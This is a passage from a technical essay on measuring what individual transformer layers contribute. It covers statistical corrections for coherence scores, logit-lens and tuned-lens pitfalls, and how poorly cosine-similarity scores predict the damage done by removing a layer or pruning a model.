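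C ≈ 1/√N

When the examples don't agree at all, the measured coherence is still 0.05 for 400 examples, 0.1 for 100 and 0.2 for 25. A language with 25 such examples will therefore seem four times as coherent as one with 400, only because it has fewer.

The correction is to report the mean cosine between distinct examples, which follows from rearranging the earlier formula for C²:

c̄ = (N C² − 1) / (N − 1)

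With N = 100 and C = 0.12, the corrected value is 0.44 / 99, or 0.004, so there is almost no agreement. The correction hardly matters at high coherence. With 100 examples, a measured coherence of 0.5 gives 0.242, compared with 0.25 from squaring it directly.

Neuroscientists use the same formula to measure how consistently nerve cells fire at one phase of a brain rhythm. *Movement-related coupling of human subthalamic nucleus spikes to cortical gamma* calls it pairwise phase consistency and advises using it with more than 50 observations. It also notes that the value can be negative. In layer analysis, this happens when updates cancel more completely than expected by chance, as in a multiple-choice test whose correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. For 100 updates that cancel completely, the corrected value is −0.010.

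Another remedy, when comparing two groups, is to make the bias about the same in both rather than remove it. *Impaired recruitment of dopamine neurons during working memory in mice* did this by leaving out cells with fewer than 50 spikes in either phase of the task, then drawing equal numbers of spikes from both phases.

How often chance produces a coherence of 0.12 depends on how many dimensions the updates use. The coherence of 100 random directions reaches 0.12 about 24% of the time in a plane, but only about 2% of the time in 50 equally used dimensions. Real updates use their dimensions unequally, so it is better to simulate the chance level from the data. Each simulation tosses a coin for every example to decide whether to keep or reverse all its update vectors, then recomputes the coherence at every layer and records the largest value. This tests whether a direction is any more common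 than its opposite.

Recording the largest value across layers matters because checking more layers makes a high value by chance more likely. In the plane, 5% of samples of 100 random directions exceed a coherence of 0.173. Over 32 independent transitions, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 81%, and keeping that chance at 5% requires a threshold of 0.254. *Spontaneous perceptual reversals are accompanied by systematic changes in pupil size* used the same method for points in time, comparing the alignment of breathing and perception with the maxima from 4,000 random shifts of the breathing data. A mean cosine of 0.004 could pass such a test and still be unimportant.

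Pooling tokens makes the chance level easy to underestimate. Suppose each of 100 examples has 100 tokens whose updates point in the same direction, but that direction is unrelated from one example to the next. The coherence over all 10,000 tokens will be about 0.1. An analyst who treats the tokens as independent expects 0.01 by chance and reports coherence ten times that level, even though the examples have no direction in common.

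When examples contribute unequally, the number that counts is smaller still. *Exercise enhances hippocampal-cortical ripple interactions in the human brain* uses an effective sample size for weighted averages:

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If wᵢ is the number of tokens in example i, a dataset with 10 examples of 550 tokens and 90 of 50 tokens has an effective size of 31. If the tokens within each example agree fully, the chance coherence is then 0.18. Averaging the updates within each example first, and scaling each average to length 1, avoids the problem.

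Resampling with replacement also inflates coherence, because a resample contains some examples more than once and identical vectors have a cosine of 1. For 100 unrelated examples, the resampled values centre on about 0.14 instead of 0.10. Taking the mean cosine over pairs, excluding any pair of copies of the same example, corrects this.

### New examples and a second readout

An analyst who picks the layer with the highest value out of 32 is likely to pick one whose value is overestimated. If every transition has a true mean KL of 0.10 nats and a standard error of 0.01, the highest measured value will be about 0.12. On new examples, the same layer will measure about 0.10. The analyst can check for this by choosing the layer, the measure and any direction on one half of the data, then computing the result once on the other half. If the peak shrinks to the level of the neighbouring layers,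 it was mostly due to selection.

Held-out data can also be used to test whether updates agree, by computing the average cosine between the mean update from one half of the data and each update in the other half. If the updates share no common direction, this average is near zero without any correction, because no update is compared with a mean that includes it. A random half of one dataset only tests the result on similar texts, so a general claim has to be tested on texts from another source, as the detector's failure on reviews by Claude Opus 5 showed.

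A faulty readout can pass all of these checks, because it can distort every example in the same way. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, an online reference page from Oliver's Notes, gives three reasons why the logit lens misreads early states. Early states typically differ in length from final states, later layers have not yet added their usual offsets, and in some models later layers rotate the directions that carry information.

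Suppose early layers store "Paris" in one direction, and layer 16 moves it unchanged to the direction the unembedding reads. The logit lens then shows a jump at layer 16. A well-trained tuned lens may show none, because its corrections for the earlier layers already make that move. Both curves are correct, but layer 16 only changed how the model represents the answer. Readers could miss that change if they used the tuned lens alone, or might think the layer supplied the answer if they used only the logit lens.

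Oliver's Notes also goes too far in claiming that the tuned lens can't create a prediction the layer doesn't contain. The lens's matrix can learn that "Eiffel" often precedes "Tower", and then decode "Tower" from a state that so far encodes only "Eiffel". An early rise in the tuned lens may therefore mean that the next word was easy to predict from the current one, rather than that the model had already predicted it.

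With the tuned lens, the readout's own contribution can be measured directly by decoding the same state hₖ twice, once with the correction for layer k and once with the correction for layer k + 1, and computing the KL between the two predictions. The profile would show this value for a layer that added nothing, so a peak no higher than that is no evidence of a change in the model. It also helps to plot the length of the residual-stream updates, which needs no readout.

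### Removing the layer

A peak that survives these checks still only describes what a layer changes. To test whether the model needs the change, skip the layer, pass its input straight to the next one, and measure how the answers differ. Hinostroza and colleagues did this for three models and compared the damage with the usual cosine score, one minus the average cosine between a layer's input and output. A low score marks a layer as irrelevant. Their alternative measures the accuracy a model loses without layer k. With a for the full model's accuracy, a₋ₖ for its accuracy without the layer, and r for the accuracy of guessing, it is

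A(k) = 1 − max(a₋ₖ − r, 0) / (a − r)

If a model scores 65% on four-option questions and 45% without the layer, then A = 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. Removing the layer eliminates half of the model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. A negative value means the model does better without the layer.

A simple case from the proof of their theorem shows how the layer with the lowest cosine score can decide every answer once later layers amplify its small change. The state has three coordinates. The model picks the right class if the first coordinate exceeds the second, and the third coordinate has no influence on the answer. With a scale of 10, the three layers do the following:

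| | State afterwards | Cosine score of the layer | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | – | −1 |
| Layer 1 adds 10 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 10) | 0.900 | −1 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 | 0 |
| Layer 3 adds ten times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.892 | 10 |

Without layer 2, the first coordinate stays at zero and layer 3 has nothing to amplify. The model ends at (0, 1, 0) and gives the wrong answer. Yet layer 2 has by far the lowest score. Layer 1 has the highest, although removing it would not change the answer.

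This failure occurs because the score is local. It measures the difference between a layer's input and output, but not what later layers do with that difference. Averaging isn't the cause, since every example passes through the same states and the mean score equals each individual score. Keeping the direction of the update wouldn't solve the problem. The signed margin in the last column attributes ten of the eleven points to layer 3, although layer 3 contributes none of them without layer 2. The theorem therefore supports intervening on the model rather than replacing a scalar with a vector.

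The same example shows a weakness of removal. Layer 2 adds the same vector to every state, so its output carries no information about the input. Removing the layer ruins the model, but replacing its output with the average output over the dataset would change nothing. Running both tests distinguishes layers that supply a constant that later layers need from layers that process the particular text.

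### How badly cosine predicts the damage

The theorem only shows that such a transformer can exist. Hinostroza and colleagues tested real models by removing layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measuring performance on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, leaving 28 per model. The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. As expected, removing layers that turn the state more tended to reduce accuracy more, but the score accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variance.

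OLMo's layer 16 is the most striking case. Its cosine score is low, but removing it lowers accuracy by 66% on average over the ten datasets and reduces the model to guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The 66% must be a share of the original accuracy, as in the formula above, because accuracy on a two-option task can fall by at most 50 percentage points before reaching chance.

The comparison may make cosine look worse than it is. It excludes four layers that obviously matter, and leaving out extreme cases usually lowers a correlation. Each layer's cosine score is also nearly the same on all ten datasets, while the layer's effect on accuracy varies, so the score couldn't predict differences between tasks even if it ranked the layers perfectly by average importance. Correlating each layer's score with its average loss over the datasets would test the ranking separately.

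The cosine and accuracy measurements also used different inputs. For the multiple-choice tasks, the cosine prompts listed all the options by letter, while the accuracy test used the standard method of scoring the text of each option in turn. For the other datasets, the cosine was an average over long sequences of joined texts, while accuracy depended on the last token of each text. A layer could therefore turn the state sharply at the tokens that decide the answer but turn it little on average. Computing the cosine at those tokens, on the same prompts, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the averaging.

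The paper also reports that cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Ranking 28 layers at random would give the wrong rank in 27 of 28 cases, or 96.4%, so cosine matched the exact rank 1.7 times as often as chance. An exact match is a strict criterion when neighbouring layers have almost equal effects.

Even after excluding small errors, the paper counts 53.6% of ranks as seriously wrong. Whether cosine beats chance on this measure depends on how many places count as a small error. A random ranking would be off by more than three places in 76.5% of cases, and by more than seven in 53.6%. Cosine would therefore be clearly better than chance if the tolerance were three places, but no better if it were seven. The correlations and the results for individual layers are stronger evidence than this percentage.

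### Whether relevance depends on the task

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, computed cosine scores on general web text, programming instructions, mathematics problems and a small set of varied instructions. The scores were similar on all four, so they concluded that one dataset was enough to decide which layers to remove. Hinostroza and colleagues read this as a claim that a layer's relevance is largely independent of the task, and their own layer-removal results contradict it. Without block 14, OLMo loses about 41% of its accuracy on the mathematics problems in MathInstruct but only about 1% on the programming instructions in CodeAlpaca. Without block 23, Mistral improves by about 25% on MathInstruct but loses about 6% on CodeAlpaca.

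The original finding needs rewording rather than discarding. The average amount by which a layer turns the state hardly depends on the dataset, but how much the answers depend on that turn can vary greatly.

The benchmark results in the 2024 paper already showed that an average can hide large differences between tasks. When He and colleagues removed the 16 lowest-scoring feed-forward parts from Llama-2-70B, average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 73.9% to 65.9%. Accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions fell from 83.8% to 53.6%, close to guessing, while accuracy on MMLU rose from 68.5% to 69.1%.

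Hinostroza and colleagues also tested the variation between datasets statistically and found it significantly larger for the accuracy measure than for cosine in all three models. Part of that gap may be noise, because the cosine score averages over many tokens, while accuracy uses only one right-or-wrong result per question. On 500 questions, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Hinostroza and colleagues found that the pattern across layers settled with about 500 samples, so noise can't explain a 41% loss, but it could explain many of the smaller differences. Computing the accuracy measure on two random halves of each dataset would show how much of the variation repeats.

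### What an accuracy loss leaves out

Accuracy loss is also an average over examples. Suppose removing a layer turns 100 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, well within chance, although the correctness of 19% of the answers has changed. The 1% loss on CodeAlpaca could hide similar changes. Reporting the two counts separately takes no further computation. Recording the change in log-probability of each correct answer also detects layers whose removal makes the correct answer less probable without changing the model's choice.

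Removing one layer at a time can also miss the importance of layers that substitute for each other. If two layers do the same job, removing either leaves the score unchanged, but removing both might lower it by 40 points. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi) instead estimates Shapley values, which average a layer's contribution over many combinations of the other layers. Here, each layer would get 20 points.

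Such interactions are large in practice. Hinostroza and colleagues removed eight of Mistral's blocks and measured accuracy on MathInstruct. Accuracy was 0.22 when they chose all eight using the initial scores, but 0.44 when they recomputed the scores after each removal, which led them to remove a different set. Block 17 was moderately important at first but became highly important after some of the later blocks were removed. A claim about one layer's importance therefore holds only for the model with its other layers in place.

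### Where cosine-based pruning works

Cosine has a good record in pruning, which aims to shrink a model rather than explain it. Hinostroza and colleagues used each method to remove a quarter of Llama-3-8B and tested the pruned models on eight benchmarks. The unpruned model averages 70.0%.

| Data used to choose the layers | Cosine score | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own training data, with a separate pruned model for each | 59.5 | 67.5 |
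| A tenth of the training data from all eight benchmarks | 60.1 | 65.0 |
| C4, a collection of general web text | 59.7 | 50.2 |

Measuring accuracy is clearly better when the task is known. With only general web text (C4), cosine beats it by more than nine points and also beats every other method in the comparison. Cosine doesn't take the task into account, which is a fault in an explanation but useful here because it keeps the choice of layers from fitting one dataset too closely. The accuracy method may also have had too little information on C4, where it counts only whether the model predicts the last token of each text.

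Much of cosine's success may come from the fact that later attention layers are often dispensable. He et al. compared several rules for removing attention layers from Mistral-7B. Average accuracy was 66.9% whether they removed 8 layers by cosine or deepest first, compared with 49.6% when they removed layers at random. Cosine did better than deepest first only when they removed 12 layers, by 64.8% to 61.5%.

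Different procedures also select different layers to remove. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compared seven selection methods that each removed seven layers from Qwen3-8B, all using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) as the criterion. Together the methods chose 19 different layers, but no layer was on all seven lists. On Llama 3.1 8B, the lists had four layers in common out of ten. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) found that the choice of dataset made little difference under mild pruning and more under aggressive pruning. A pruned model that performs well is therefore weak evidence that the removed layers were the unimportant ones.

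Further training weakens that evidence again. After Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned the models that had lost a quarter of their layers, average accuracy was 73.2% when the removed layers had been chosen by accuracy loss, 72.6% when chosen by cosine, and 62.7% when chosen at random. But with half the layers removed, accuracy loss kept a clear lead over cosine even after fine-tuning.

Accuracy may not be the only property worth preserving when layers are removed. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) scores attention layers by cosine similarity on just eight sequences of 2,048 tokens and removes up to 16 layers. It notes that this largely preserves accuracy, and examines how it affects the faithfulness of the model's explanations and whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Analysts who call a layer redundant should say which of these properties they tested.

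Cosine also takes far less compute, because it scores every layer in one pass through the data, while accuracy loss needs one pass per layer. Pruning a quarter of Llama-3-8B took 8.6 minutes on average with cosine and 4.6 hours with accuracy loss. Checking a claim about one peak doesn't require testing every layer, though. Removing the peak layer, its two neighbours and two low-scoring layers, one at a time, takes five passes, plus one for the intact model. If removing the neighbours does as much damage as removing the peak layer, the peak does not identify a special layer.
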